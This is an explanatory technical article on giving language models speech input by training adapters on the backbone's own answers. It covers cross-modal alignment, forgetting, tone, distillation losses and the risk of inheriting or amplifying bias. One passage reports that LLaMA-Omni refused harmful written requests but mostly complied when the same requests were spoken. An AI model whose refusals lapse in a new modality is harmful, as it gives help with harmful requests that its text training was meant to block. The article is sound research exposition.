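# Training a language model on its own answers to give it a new modality, and the risk of amplifying its biases

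## How a language model is given a new kind of input

A large language model generates text one piece at a time, choosing each piece using probabilities that it computes from everything before it. Many such models accept only text. Engineers can add another kind of input, or *modality*, such as speech, other sounds or images, without building a new model. They connect the model to a network that already processes audio or images, and train the connection. Each training example pairs an input in the new modality with a *target*, the text that the model should produce in response. One widely used method takes the targets from the language model itself. The model first answers a written version of a recording, such as its transcript, and engineers then train the extended model to give the same answer to the recording. This method is inexpensive and tends to preserve the model's earlier abilities,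 but it also carries over any habits and prejudices in the answers, and may strengthen them under some conditions.

### From a recording to a written answer

Most of the research concerns speech and audio, so a spoken sentence makes a good example. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-second clip in which a woman says, slowly and very quietly, "If not me, then who?" The clip comes with a written instruction to describe its core briefly.

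The clip begins as 48,000 numbers, at 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech data. A pretrained *encoder* turns them into a much shorter series of vectors, each a list of numbers describing a slice of the sound. *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following* (2026) describes a system from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler. Its encoder produces 50 vectors a second, each 1,024 numbers long, so it would turn the clip into 150 vectors. A small trainable network, the *adapter*, then compresses the series about eightfold, to 6.25 vectors a second, and widens each vector to 2,560 numbers, the input size of that system's language model. The language model would receive about 19 vectors for the clip, while the same sentence in writing would take about seven tokens, the word-sized pieces in which a language model reads text.

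The language model, here called the *backbone*, then receives the adapted vectors and those of the written instruction as one sequence. It generates its answer token by token, as in ordinary text generation.

Developers usually keep the large pretrained parts *frozen*, meaning that training doesn't change their weights. Lu and colleagues freeze both the encoder and the backbone and train only the adapter, which has 131 million of the 8.8 billion parameters, or about 1.5%. But practice varies among the systems that Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) analyze in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*. SALMONN freezes its speech encoder but adds small trainable matrices to the backbone (a technique known as LoRA), while Phi-4-Multimodal freezes its backbone and trains the encoder during a first stage.

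*DirectSpeech2LLM* (Yadav, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) splits what the adapter has to learn into geometry and timing. The adapter's vectors should lie near the region that the backbone's own word vectors occupy, because a frozen backbone tolerates small departures from familiar input but degrades sharply beyond that. The number of vectors should also depend on what the speaker said, but under fixed compression, slow speech produces more vectors than fast speech for the same words.

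The evidence suggests that an adapter turns speech into something only partly like a transcript. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues matched each adapter output to the nearest token in the backbone's vocabulary. In a French example, the nearest token for "mort" (died) was "died", but for "mardi" (Tuesday) it was "Sunday". Depending on the model and the language, their method could interpret up to half the words, and the rest had no recognisable match. Lu and colleagues found that the backbone's audio and text representations of the same concept hardly matched in the early layers, then abruptly became similar around layer 22. So the adapter seems to supply input that the backbone can work with, and much of the matching happens deeper in the backbone. For speech, Lu and colleagues' system also gives the backbone an automatic transcript along with the adapter's vectors, so its scores on spoken content don't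 measure the adapter alone.

### How training uses a target

During training the model receives the audio *x* and the instruction *q*, and computes a probability for each token of the target *y* in turn, given the target's earlier tokens. The loss is the average next-token cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, q)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the target. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token that actually comes next. Training calculates how a small change in each adapter weight would alter the loss, tracing the effect through the frozen backbone, and adjusts only the adapter.

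*Perplexity* is the exponential of this average, $e^{\mathcal{L}}$. It measures how unlikely a text is under a model. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of one half per token. Before any audio training, perplexity shows how far a set of targets is from what the backbone would write anyway. Lu and colleagues scored targets with the backbone Llama 3.1 8B. Its own targets had a perplexity of 1.61, compared with 2.20 for those from the larger Llama 3.1 70B, 3.54 for those from Qwen2.5 and 4.85 for those from Gemma 3. The typical probability per token ranges from about 0.62 for the backbone's own targets to about 0.21 for Gemma 3's. The backbone's own text scored low partly because of the sampling settings, which made every model pick its most likely token almost every time.

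### Three sources of targets

People can write the targets. Human transcripts are the simplest case, and some datasets add hand-written questions and answers.

A different model can write the targets. In the usual method, described in the survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a developer gives a transcript to a model such as ChatGPT, perhaps with notes on the speaker's age or emotion, and asks for a question and an answer. Targets written by people or by other models are *external targets*.

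The backbone can also write its own targets, called *self-generated targets*. It cannot yet process the recording, so it gets a *text stand-in*. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2023) used plain transcripts in *BLSP*, an early speech system of this type. Lu and colleagues used fuller descriptions. For the three-second clip, their description gives the words and their timing, then lists the emotion as sad, the speaker as female, the pitch as normal, the volume as very low and the speed as slow. The backbone reads this with an instruction drawn at random from several thousand, and its reply becomes the target. Training then pairs the reply with the audio instead of the stand-in.

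Models respond quite differently to the same stand-in. Llama 3.1 wrote of a melancholic, introspective tone, while Qwen2.5 quoted the sentence and described the pitch and speed. An adapter trained on Qwen's replies for a Llama backbone has to capture the sound and also push Llama towards Qwen's writing style. Lu and colleagues argue that the second task interferes with the first, a claim that needs separate examination.

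Self-generation also gets around a shortage of data. Each example for instruction training needs a matching recording, request and good answer, and few such collections exist. Spoken requests are especially hard to collect because people have to record them, while a language model can generate thousands of written ones. For *Do What I Say*, Züfle, Papi and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 speakers to read 90 instructions in each of 11 languages, which produced 3 hours and 17 minutes of audio, intended for testing rather than training.

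In *YODAS v3*, Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million hours of openly licensed speech with transcripts from YouTube, in 147 languages. People wrote only 3.7% of the subtitles. Software produced the rest, so a stand-in from this source may contain recognition errors, and the backbone will respond to them as if they were the speaker's words. Any transcript can be combined with any number of instructions. Lu and colleagues got about 5 million training examples from 7,000 hours of audio.

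### Forgetting, and two meanings of "alignment"

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities through later training. A model trained heavily on transcription may become worse at arithmetic or general knowledge, even when the questions are written.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models*, distinguish two faults that can both lower a speech model's scores. Forgetting is a drop on written questions from the original text model to the speech model built from it. Modality inequivalence is a drop within one model when the same questions are spoken instead of written. LLaMA-Omni, a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B, showed both. On VoiceBench, a set of tests for voice assistants, the original model scored 81.43 overall on the written questions, while LLaMA-Omni scored 74.26 on the written questions and 37.51 on the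 spoken ones. Forgetting therefore accounted for the smaller part of the decline.

Freezing the backbone prevents forgetting on written input almost by definition, because the weights that process text stay the same. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026) gives this as the reason for freezing. Freezing helps much less with spoken input. Freeze-Omni, which keeps its backbone frozen, scored 54.72 on the spoken questions, while its backbone scored 79.14 on the written ones. A frozen backbone can even stop following instructions that come with speech. After training on transcription alone, a model keeps transcribing when the user asks for a translation, which Yadav and colleagues call prompt overfitting.

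The literature uses the word "alignment" in two senses. *Cross-modal alignment* means that the backbone treats an input in the new modality as it treats the equivalent text. In AI safety, alignment usually means that a model behaves as its developers or users intend, for instance by refusing to help with a crime. Arora and colleagues use the word both ways, for matching speech to text and for training on human preferences. The "behavior alignment" in the subtitle of *BLSP* is cross-modal. It means that the model responds to a recording as it would to the transcript, whether or not the response is good.

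Self-generated targets get credit for both. A backbone that refuses harmful written requests should also refuse harmful spoken ones if it treats speech like text, but models can treat the two very differently. In the tests of *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation*, LLaMA-Omni scored 98.46 for safety on harmful written requests and 11.35 on the same requests spoken aloud. It still had its *trained behaviour*, meaning the refusals and other conduct that the backbone had learned before speech was added, but this behaviour did not carry over to speech. Qwen2-Audio scored 96.73 for safety in both writing and speech, although its overall score dropped from 64.54 in writing to 55.35 in speech, so refusals can carry over when much else does not. A claim that a model behaves safely in a new modality therefore needs a test with harmful requests in that modality, because a good score on other spoken questions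 does not show that the model will refuse harmful ones.

### Inherited and amplified bias

Suppose a backbone, given transcripts of requests, recommends nursing to women 10 percentage points more often than to men with the same qualifications. After audio training, the model is given equivalent requests as audio. If the gap is still about 10 points, the model has an *inherited bias*. If the gap is 16 points, and the increase is larger than chance would explain, the bias is *amplified* by 6 points.

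To show inheritance, researchers have to run the same items through the original backbone as text and through the trained model as speech, and find tendencies of similar strength. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *VoiceBBQ*. They converted a benchmark of social stereotypes into speech, with 16 synthetic voices for each item, and compared two speech models with their backbones. Across 11 categories of bias, Qwen2-Audio's scores on ambiguous questions correlated with its backbone's at 0.84, which the researchers take as evidence that it largely inherits the backbone's patterns. But a correlation doesn't show whether the biases are equally strong. On age, for example, the speech model's score was about half its backbone's (−0.13 compared with −0.27, where zero means no bias).

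*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners, defines bias amplification as the gap between groups in a model's predictions minus the gap in its training data. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) also uses the training data as its baseline, and tests whether image-captioning models write more biased captions than the human ones they learned from. When a model is trained on its own answers, the relevant baseline is the model that wrote them, tested on the same items with the same sampling settings. Otherwise a change in sampling could be mistaken for an effect of training.

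The speech encoder may also introduce bias, and a voice carries information that a transcript lacks. Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models*, found that the LLaMA-Omni models leaned towards stereotypically male answers whatever the speaker's gender, and traced this mainly to the Whisper speech encoder. That attribution seems unsettled, since most of the models also agreed moderately with their text-only backbones on the stereotyped questions. Comparing answers to male and female voices speaking identical words would not have revealed this lean, because it was present for both. Detecting it also requires a comparison with the text-only backbone.

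Papers also differ in their terms. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines "bias inheritance" as the propagation and amplification of bias, so a finding of bias inheritance may be about either.

### One round or a loop

In the speech systems described so far that use self-generated targets, the original backbone generates all the targets before audio training starts, so nothing the adapter learns can affect them. A bias may still grow within this single round, for instance if the sampling settings favour the most common answer or if somebody selects which answers to keep.

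In a loop, each trained model writes the training targets for the next. A small shift in one round carries over into the next, and the shifts can add up to *drift*, a cumulative change in the outputs. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in text models. When they repeated the fine-tuning on model-written data, the bias grew over the rounds and eventually harmed results for the majority group as well.

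That result does not automatically apply to a speech model with a frozen backbone. If such a model generates new targets from transcripts, it uses the unchanged backbone without the adapter, so the new targets come from the same distribution as the old ones. Training affects later targets only if it changes the backbone's weights or if the model generates those targets from the recordings, which pass through the adapter.

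## Training on the model's written answers to transcripts

Speech researchers began using self-generated targets in 2023 with BLSP, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba, and AudioChatLlama, from Meta and the University of Cambridge. Both teams used plain transcripts as the text that stood in for the speech.

### The two steps of BLSP

In the first step, Wang and colleagues gave the backbone an instruction to continue a text "in a coherent and engaging style" in fewer than 40 words, followed by a transcript. In the second step, they kept the instruction, replaced the transcript with the recording, and trained the adapter so that the backbone would produce the same continuation.

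Suppose somebody says, "The ferry was late again this morning." Given the transcript, the backbone might continue, "so the passengers crowded into the café on the pier and waited for the fog to lift." In training, the recording replaces the transcript as input, and this continuation is the target. The target doesn't contain the words "ferry" or "late", but to lower the loss, the adapter has to convey enough of the meaning to make waiting passengers and a pier likely. If its vectors were closer to "fairy" than to "ferry", the backbone would give "pier" a much lower probability.

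Wang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the backbone, first fine-tuning it on 52,000 written instructions and then freezing it. The encoder, also frozen, came from Whisper-small, a speech recogniser. An adapter of three convolution layers and a small bottleneck layer connected the two and shortened the encoder's output eightfold. The adapter was trained once on each of 8.8 million pairs of recordings and continuations, made from three public collections of English speech. Its test scores levelled off after about 6 million pairs.

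Continuation was chosen because it resembles the next-token prediction that language models first learn from, and because it produces varied text that doesn't favour any one task. An earlier experiment with a narrower task had failed badly.

### Why transcription-only training failed

Wang and colleagues first trained a model to output the transcripts themselves, using the same architecture and recordings. They put one of 100 differently worded requests for a transcription before each recording. The resulting model transcribed well, with a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) of 3.7% on the audiobook collection LibriSpeech. But it transcribed the speech regardless of the instruction. It scored 0.0 on two translation tests, two tests of recognising a speaker's intent and one test of classifying sentiment, where random guessing would have got some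 labels right.

The instruction had little effect on the backbone's internal vectors. Wang and colleagues compared the final-layer vector just before the answer begins under instructions to continue, classify the sentiment, transcribe and translate. For the same recording, the cosine similarity between instructions was at least 0.991, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Under the same instruction, the similarity between a recording and its transcript was only 0.11 to 0.33. After training on continuations, the similarity between instructions fell to between 0.28 and 0.75, and the similarity between recording and transcript rose to between 0.79 and 0.90.

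The frozen backbone could still translate written text, so the fault must lie in the adapter's vectors. Nothing in the training forced them to represent only the speech. Every example called for a transcript, so vectors that also worked as a hidden instruction to transcribe would lower the loss, and the written instruction became redundant. *AzeroS* (2026) describes a related loss of information, in which audio layers trained on a single unvarying task keep only the features that the task needs and discard others, such as emotion and the speaker's identity.

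Other groups ran into the same problem, which *SALMONN* (2023) calls task over-fitting. After training on a set of speech and audio tasks, that model followed none of the prompts that asked for a story about a recording. A short extra stage of training raised the rate to 100%. Halving the strength of the small matrices added to the backbone also restored such abilities without further training, which suggests the earlier training had overridden them without erasing them. *Wav2Prompt* (2024) reports that a system trained on transcription had trouble with requests for translation.

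The zeros in the BLSP experiment depend on the set-up. In *AlignFormer*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained an adapter on 38,000 hours of transcribed English with a frozen backbone. The model followed 15% of new instructions when the instruction came before the audio in training, as it did in BLSP, and 85% when the audio came first. They suggest that the adapter overfits to an instruction that always opens the sequence, whereas putting the audio first changes the opening with every recording, which works like a large set of different prompts. Varying the wording alone can't be enough, since BLSP's hundred phrasings didn't help. Fan and colleagues also built an adapter that produces roughly one vector per token of speech. With that adapter and the audio first, the model followed 99% of new instructions.

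Experiments from October 2026 come closer to identifying the cause. Yadav and colleagues trained only on 960 hours of transcribed English speech, then asked for German translations and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. A conventional version scored 1.30. When the training loss also tied each speech vector to the backbone's vectors for written tokens, the score rose to 15.87. Adding a term that pulled the vectors even closer raised it to 19.02. Transcribing the speech first and then translating the text scored about 20.

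One variant in the same experiments adds a fixed filler vector to the start of every recording's sequence. The conventional version scored 1.71 with the filler and 18.43 when Yadav and colleagues deleted it at test time. Most of the tendency to transcribe was evidently stored in that one vector, which is good evidence for the idea of a hidden instruction.

So a transcript can serve as a target if something else keeps the adapter's output close to ordinary text input. BLSP avoided the problem through its data alone. Its targets were continuations, which vary too much for a fixed hidden instruction to explain, so the adapter had to convey what the speaker said.

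### What BLSP could do

Wang and colleagues tested general question answering on 1,460 recordings. ChatGPT wrote a question about each transcript and judged whether each system's answer was acceptable. The most informative comparison is between BLSP and a system that transcribes the speech and passes the text to the same backbone. That system's recogniser used the same encoder, adapter design and training recordings as BLSP.

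| System | Acceptable answers (%) | Translation (BLEU, CoVoST-2) | Intent (% correct, FSC) | Sentiment (% correct) | Word error rate (%, LibriSpeech) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True transcript, then backbone | 94.5 | 21.9 | 72.4 | 75.0 | 5.6 |
| Matched recogniser, then backbone | 88.6 | 13.2 | 60.4 | 74.7 | 10.8 |
| Adapter trained only on transcription | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| BLSP | 88.5 | 12.7 | 60.9 | 76.0 | 10.4 |
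| BLSP with 10% repetition data | 88.3 | 13.8 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 6.4 |

ChatGPT accepted 88.5% of BLSP's answers and 88.6% of the matched system's, so training on continuations conveyed about as much usable content as a comparable recogniser. Both scored about 6 points below the backbone with true transcripts. The gap narrowed with a stronger recogniser, as the backbone reached 91.3% when the full Whisper-small model transcribed the speech. ChatGPT was given only text to judge, so the test could not detect whether a system had missed the speaker's tone.

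BLSP was weaker on exact wording. Part of its 10.4% word error rate comes from the backbone, which had a 5.6% error rate even when it only had to repeat a correct written transcript. The rest probably comes from using continuations as training targets. "The ferry was late" and "the boat was delayed" lead to much the same continuation, so the loss does little to make the adapter distinguish them.

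Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model on data in which a tenth of the examples had the instruction to repeat the words. The targets for these examples were human transcripts rather than text the backbone had written. The error rate fell from 10.4% to 6.4% on LibriSpeech and from 23.1% to 8.1% on recorded TED talks. Scores also rose on both translation tests, by 1.1 and 2.6 BLEU points, and on both intent recognition tests. Sentiment and question answering scores barely changed. One of the intent scores, 77.5%, is higher than the backbone's score with perfect transcripts, so that test probably measures something besides comprehension, such as how consistently a model uses only the permitted labels.

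Transcription improved most of the scores when it made up a tenth of the training data, but training on transcription alone ruined instruction-following.

When users spoke Mandarin to the model, it always replied in English. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the continuations it was trained on, which were all in English. Its training speech was also all English, but it could still translate some German speech into English, with a BLEU score of 13.1 compared with 5.3 for the matched system, which used an English-only recogniser.

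### Equal meaning, equal response

In *AudioChatLlama*, Fathullah, Wu and colleagues (2023) stated the underlying premise more generally: the model should respond identically to a recording and a text that have the same meaning. They dropped the instruction to continue, gave the backbone, Llama-2-chat 7B, each transcript as though a user had typed it, and used its reply as the target for the recording. They trained the whole audio encoder and kept the backbone frozen.

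The recordings came from the English part of Multilingual LibriSpeech, about 45,000 hours of audiobooks cut into pieces of up to 20 seconds. Few of these make sense as messages to a chatbot. When one passage said that a man named Raniero had married Francesca, the daughter of a wise and influential man, Llama replied, "Ah, I see!", repeated the facts and asked whether the user wanted to know more about the family. When another contained an old declaration of war with a signature, it apologised and refused to provide a forged signature. Fathullah and colleagues kept such replies as targets because they only needed the model to reply to a recording as it had to the transcript.

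The first test measured the perplexity of replies that Llama had written from true transcripts. On held-out audiobooks it was 1.383 given the transcript, 1.544 given the recording, and 1.575 given the output of the best separate recogniser, which got 7.5% of the words wrong. On trivia questions read by a synthetic voice, the three figures were 1.273, 1.422 and 1.709. The measure somewhat favours AudioChatLlama because, unlike the two-stage system, it was trained to predict such replies.

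Human evaluators then checked whether the answers agreed with reference answers, on 50 questions at each of three levels of recognition difficulty.

| Questions | Recogniser's word error rate | Recogniser, then Llama: correct | AudioChatLlama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice | 37.5% | 40% | 52% |
| Synthetic voice | 14.3% | 60% | 70% |
| Synthetic voice | 4.3% | 80% | 80% |
| Human speakers | 31.5% | 42% | 48% |
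| Human speakers | 13.3% | 50% | 58% |
| Human speakers | 3.5% | 80% | 78% |

The largest difference, 12 points, is six questions out of 50, which chance could easily produce. The advantage appears in all four of the harder groups, but Fathullah and colleagues sorted the questions by the recogniser's own errors, so those groups contain the questions on which the competing system had already failed. A fairer test would sort the questions by something independent of both systems, such as background noise.

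Individual examples show how direct audio input could help or hurt. When a user asked about a "github repo fork", the recogniser wrote "gi hub reble fork" and Llama answered about something called GiRemote, while AudioChatLlama answered the actual question. But when a user asked about the historian Joseph Scaliger, the recogniser got every word right and AudioChatLlama described the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Unlike a transcript, which commits the system to a particular spelling, adapted vectors can leave several possibilities open, and the backbone may then produce a more familiar name.

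The premise holds reasonably well for content in both projects. A model trained to respond to speech as it would to the transcript gives answers about as good as those of a two-stage system built from similar parts.

### When tone should change the answer

Two recordings of the same words can call for different replies. Someone who says "I'm fine" through tears probably needs a follow-up, while someone who says it cheerfully doesn't.

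Training on replies to transcripts cannot teach this difference. If *t*(*x*) is the transcript of recording *x*, and *f* gives the backbone's reply to a text, with sampling settings that always produce the same reply, then the target for *x* is *f*(*t*(*x*)). Two recordings with the same transcript therefore have the same target, however different the voices are. Tone can lower the loss only where it helps to identify the words. Otherwise, an adapter can discard tone without raising the loss, and a model whose reply changed with tone would do worse on the training objective.

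Later tests of BLSP fit this account. In *BLSP-Emo*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked a newer BLSP model to choose among five emotions for requests in an expressive synthetic voice. It was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the backbone given only the written words. Both scored 11.1% on RAVDESS, a set of acted recordings. The model evidently based its answers on the wording. A text model can respond sympathetically to a request about avoiding traffic jams because the topic suggests frustration, but it cannot detect that someone asked for a five-step decision process in an angry voice.

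Audio models trained without self-generated targets can also neglect tone. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on the same sentences spoken in seven styles. A simple classifier could identify the style from the upper layers of each model's audio encoder with 82 to 85% accuracy. But when the three models that can generate answers were asked to describe the tone, only 19.7 to 53.7% of their answers matched the style, compared with 14.3% by chance. In Qwen2-Audio, the weakest of the three, the style could still be identified with 78 to 80% accuracy throughout the backbone. Some of the gap comes from the open-ended question, since few people would describe a voice as "enunciated". Still, one model labelled "Go to hell!" angry in all seven styles, including whispering and laughing. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* similarly found that models tended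 to give the answer implied by the words when tested on 2,000 synthetic clips whose words contradict the voice.

A model can therefore miss tone because the adapter never passes it on, or because the backbone receives it and doesn't use it. A better encoder would fix neither problem if the training targets never depend on tone.

### Putting the emotion into the target

The remedy is to change the text that stands in for the speech. In *Frozen Large Language Models Can Perceive Paralinguistic Aspects of Speech*, Kang, Jia and colleagues (2024) placed a tag such as "happy" or "whisper" before each transcript and told the backbone, Llama 3 8B, to respond as if the user were speaking that way. The backbone stayed frozen throughout. During training, the speech encoder received the recording without the tag, so the backbone could match the reply only if the encoder conveyed the speaker's manner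 as well as the words.

The training data was about 2,500 hours of speech with labels for 15 emotions and styles. Most of it came from about 21,000 people who were not voice actors. Voice actors recorded the other 192 hours. In much of that speech, they say the same sentences in several styles, or say sentences whose content doesn't match the emotion, so the words alone don't reliably indicate the label. The test set had 2,157 recordings of two actors who were not in the training data. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, scored the answers from 1 to 10.

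The cleanest comparison is between two models trained on the same recordings, one with replies to plain transcripts as targets and the other with emotion-conditioned replies. The first scored 5.59 for response to emotion and the second scored 7.56. Overall quality rose only slightly, from 7.57 to 7.79. When an actor laughed while saying "I can't believe I ripped my pants", the first model called it frustrating. A version trained on emotion-conditioned replies called it hilarious and asked whether it had been a dare. The judge belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the targets and may have scored familiar wording higher, but this could hardly explain a two-point gain on emotion alongside such a small gain in quality.

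Kang and colleagues also tested whether the speech vectors had changed. A simple classifier identified the correct style from the plain model's vectors 31.2% of the time and from the emotion-conditioned model's vectors 68.2% of the time, where chance is about 7%. So much of the tone was already missing from the plain model's vectors before they reached the backbone. Adding direct training on emotion labels and spoken-scene descriptions raised the model's accuracy at naming the style from 41.3% to 81.5%, but its score for responding to emotion stayed at 7.54. Naming an emotion and taking it into account seem to be partly separate skills, and training on replies teaches the second.

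The instruction that produced the targets also told the backbone not to apologise or mention being an AI. Kang and colleagues left this instruction out when they trained on the recordings, but the encoder still had to reproduce replies written under it. Its vectors therefore presumably carry some of the instruction's effect into every spoken conversation. This resembles the hidden instruction to transcribe but is milder.

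In BLSP-Emo, Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to continuations. They asked the backbone to continue each transcript in a way that reflected a labelled emotion, then trained the model to produce that continuation from the audio. Like Kang and colleagues, they trained the speech encoder, but they also added small trainable matrices to the backbone and preceded each recording with an instruction to continue it according to its emotional tone. Accuracy at recognising emotion rose from 36.8% to 83.8%, while GPT-4's rating of answer quality rose from 8.6 to 8.8 out of 10. They also trained a comparison model on the same recordings with only the emotion label as the target. It recognised emotions nearly as well, at 80.3%, but its answer quality was rated only 1.9. Training on this narrow set of targets had displaced general instruction-following, as training on transcripts had.

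Later systems give the model emotional information in different ways. *RE-LLM* (2026) generates the expected responses under specified emotions, as Kang and colleagues did, and adds a separate frozen encoder for emotional cues. *FreezeEmpath* (2026) keeps the backbone frozen and appends an emotion vector to the speech sequence. It aligns this vector with the written emotion label.

A model can learn from a label only the distinctions the label names. If two people say the same sentence and both recordings are labeled "sad", the training targets are the same even if one speaker is a child or an alarm is ringing in the background. For the targets to reflect these differences, the text that stands in for the audio also has to describe the speaker and the surrounding sounds.

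## Matching the model's probabilities instead of its written answers

A fuller text stand-in changes what the backbone responds to, but a written target still records only the tokens the backbone picked, not the probabilities it gave the others. Suppose the backbone has started a reply with "I'm sorry the ferry was" and gives "late" a probability of 0.8 and "delayed" 0.2. The written target will contain only one of these words, so a model trained on it gets no indication that the other would also have been fine but "purple" would not.

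Developers can instead keep the probabilities and train the model to reproduce them. This is a form of *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. In the simplest speech version, the teacher and student use the same backbone, but the teacher receives the transcript and the student receives the recording through an adapter.

### Measuring the difference between two sets of probabilities

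The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. If *P*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for token *w* and *Q*(*w*) is the student's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The result is zero when the two distributions give every token the same probability and positive otherwise. If "late" and "delayed" are the only options and the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives a different number, the reverse KL divergence.

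| Student's probabilities for "late" and "delayed" | Forward KL (teacher's weighting) | Reverse KL (student's weighting) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Forward KL is high when the student gives almost no probability to a word that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL mostly penalises words that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher, so it penalises the student less for dropping one of the teacher's alternatives.

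With enough written replies to the same transcript, the student would also learn 0.8 and 0.2, provided the backbone samples those replies at its ordinary probabilities, because the average loss on them then equals the forward KL plus a constant. In practice, each pair of recording and instruction usually gets only one reply. If the backbone instead always picks its most likely token, as it nearly did in the work of Lu and colleagues, the target always contains "late", and training pushes that word's probability towards 1.

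KL divergence also tracks how well speech models perform. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) trained many speech versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. For each version, they measured the divergence between its predictions from text and those it made when speech replaced parts of the text. Its logarithm explained 75% of the variation in accuracy on spoken benchmarks when they predicted each model's accuracy from the others. With more data, the divergence grew when models trained on the words of speech corpora and shrank when they trained on the backbone's probabilities for the same passages. This doesn't isolate the benefit of using probabilities, because people had written or spoken the corpus text. Training on the backbone's own written answers would have been a closer comparison.

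### DiVA's two losses

Held, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a full voice assistant, DiVA, in *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*. Held, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published a longer account under the same title. The backbone is Llama 3 8B Instruct, which stays frozen. The adapter starts from the weights of Whisper-large-v3's decoder, the part of that speech recogniser that produces transcripts. The adapter converts every recording into 448 vectors. The training data is 3,500 hours of English read aloud by 93,725 volunteers, with transcripts but no instructions or written answers.

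One loss works on the backbone's input. A transcript of *N* tokens has *N* word vectors, $e_1$ to $e_N$. The token-alignment loss adds up their distances from the last *N* of the adapter's 448 vectors, $a_1$ to $a_{448}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{in}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert e_n - a_{448-N+n} \rVert_2$$

Held and colleagues chose the last vectors because each vector can draw on those before it, so a correction at the end affects the whole series. In their evaluation data, the median transcript had 15 tokens and the longest had 39. More than 90% of the vectors therefore remain free, and Held and colleagues meant them to carry information such as accent and tone. But they acknowledge that training can only teach the model vocal cues that are statistically related to the words.

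The other loss works on the output. Just before the backbone predicts a token, its last layer produces a hidden state *h*, a list of numbers. A fixed matrix *O* turns *h* into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Calculating the KL divergence requires the scores for the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3. DiVA's loss compares the two hidden states directly, and these have only 4,096 numbers each:

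$$L_{\mathrm{out}} = \lVert h_{\mathrm{audio}} - h_{\mathrm{text}} \rVert_2$$

A lemma justifies the substitution. The teacher and student share the frozen matrix *O*, so equal hidden states give equal scores and probabilities, and the KL divergence is zero. Zero divergence doesn't imply equal hidden states, because softmax gives the same probabilities when every score rises by the same amount.

A smaller distance between hidden states doesn't always mean a smaller KL divergence. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, where the first sets the log-odds between two words and the second has no effect. If the teacher's state is (0, 0), a student at (1, 0) has a divergence of 0.12, while a student at (0, 3) is three times as far away but has a divergence of zero. An extremely small distance does guarantee a small divergence, because the probabilities change smoothly with the hidden state. But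 an adapter that has to handle thousands of voices will rarely match a hidden state exactly, and the closest imperfect match may not give the most similar output.

Held and colleagues support this with a small experiment in which they adjusted a single hidden state for 100 steps, using a random output matrix and 32,000 possible tokens. Minimising the distance led to a lower final KL divergence than minimising the KL divergence itself, especially for hidden states with many dimensions. This is decent evidence that distance is easier to optimise, but the hidden state in the experiment could move anywhere, so an exact match was always possible.

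The output loss covers only the first token of the reply. Held and colleagues argue that the probabilities for one token already carry a lot of information about the text before it, but the training doesn't directly check any later tokens.

### What each loss contributed

Held and colleagues trained versions of DiVA with one loss removed, and other versions with a different adapter.

| Version | Question answering | Classifying emotion, sarcasm and humour | Translation (BLEU) |
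|---|---|---|---|
| Full DiVA | 55.17 | 48.70 | 13.80 |
| Output loss only | 52.55 | 34.69 | 0.53 |
| Token alignment only | 35.43 | 32.21 | 0.01 |
| Both losses, adapter trained from scratch | 47.63 | 47.27 | 0.00 |
| Both losses, simpler adapter | 29.48 | 33.85 | 0.00 |

When trained with the output loss alone, the model answered questions nearly as well as full DiVA but could hardly translate. It replied to the speech and did not follow the written instruction. Across seven target languages, it produced the requested language 1.4% of the time, compared with 74% for full DiVA. Full DiVA did worst in Japanese, at 28%, partly because Llama 3 tends to write Japanese in Latin letters.

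The failure may arise because no training example has a written instruction and the output loss always rewards the start of a direct reply. The speech vectors could therefore carry a hidden instruction to reply directly, much as they carried a hidden instruction to transcribe after transcription-only training. Tying the speech vectors to the backbone's word vectors helped in both cases.

Token alignment alone gave incoherent text, including headings unrelated to the speech. The output was never in the requested language, and the classifications were no better than guessing. Small errors in the input vectors can evidently change the output greatly, and this loss doesn't measure the output. Using both losses doesn't seem to be enough either. The versions in the last two rows used both and scored zero for translation, so following instructions also depended on starting the adapter from Whisper's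 decoder.

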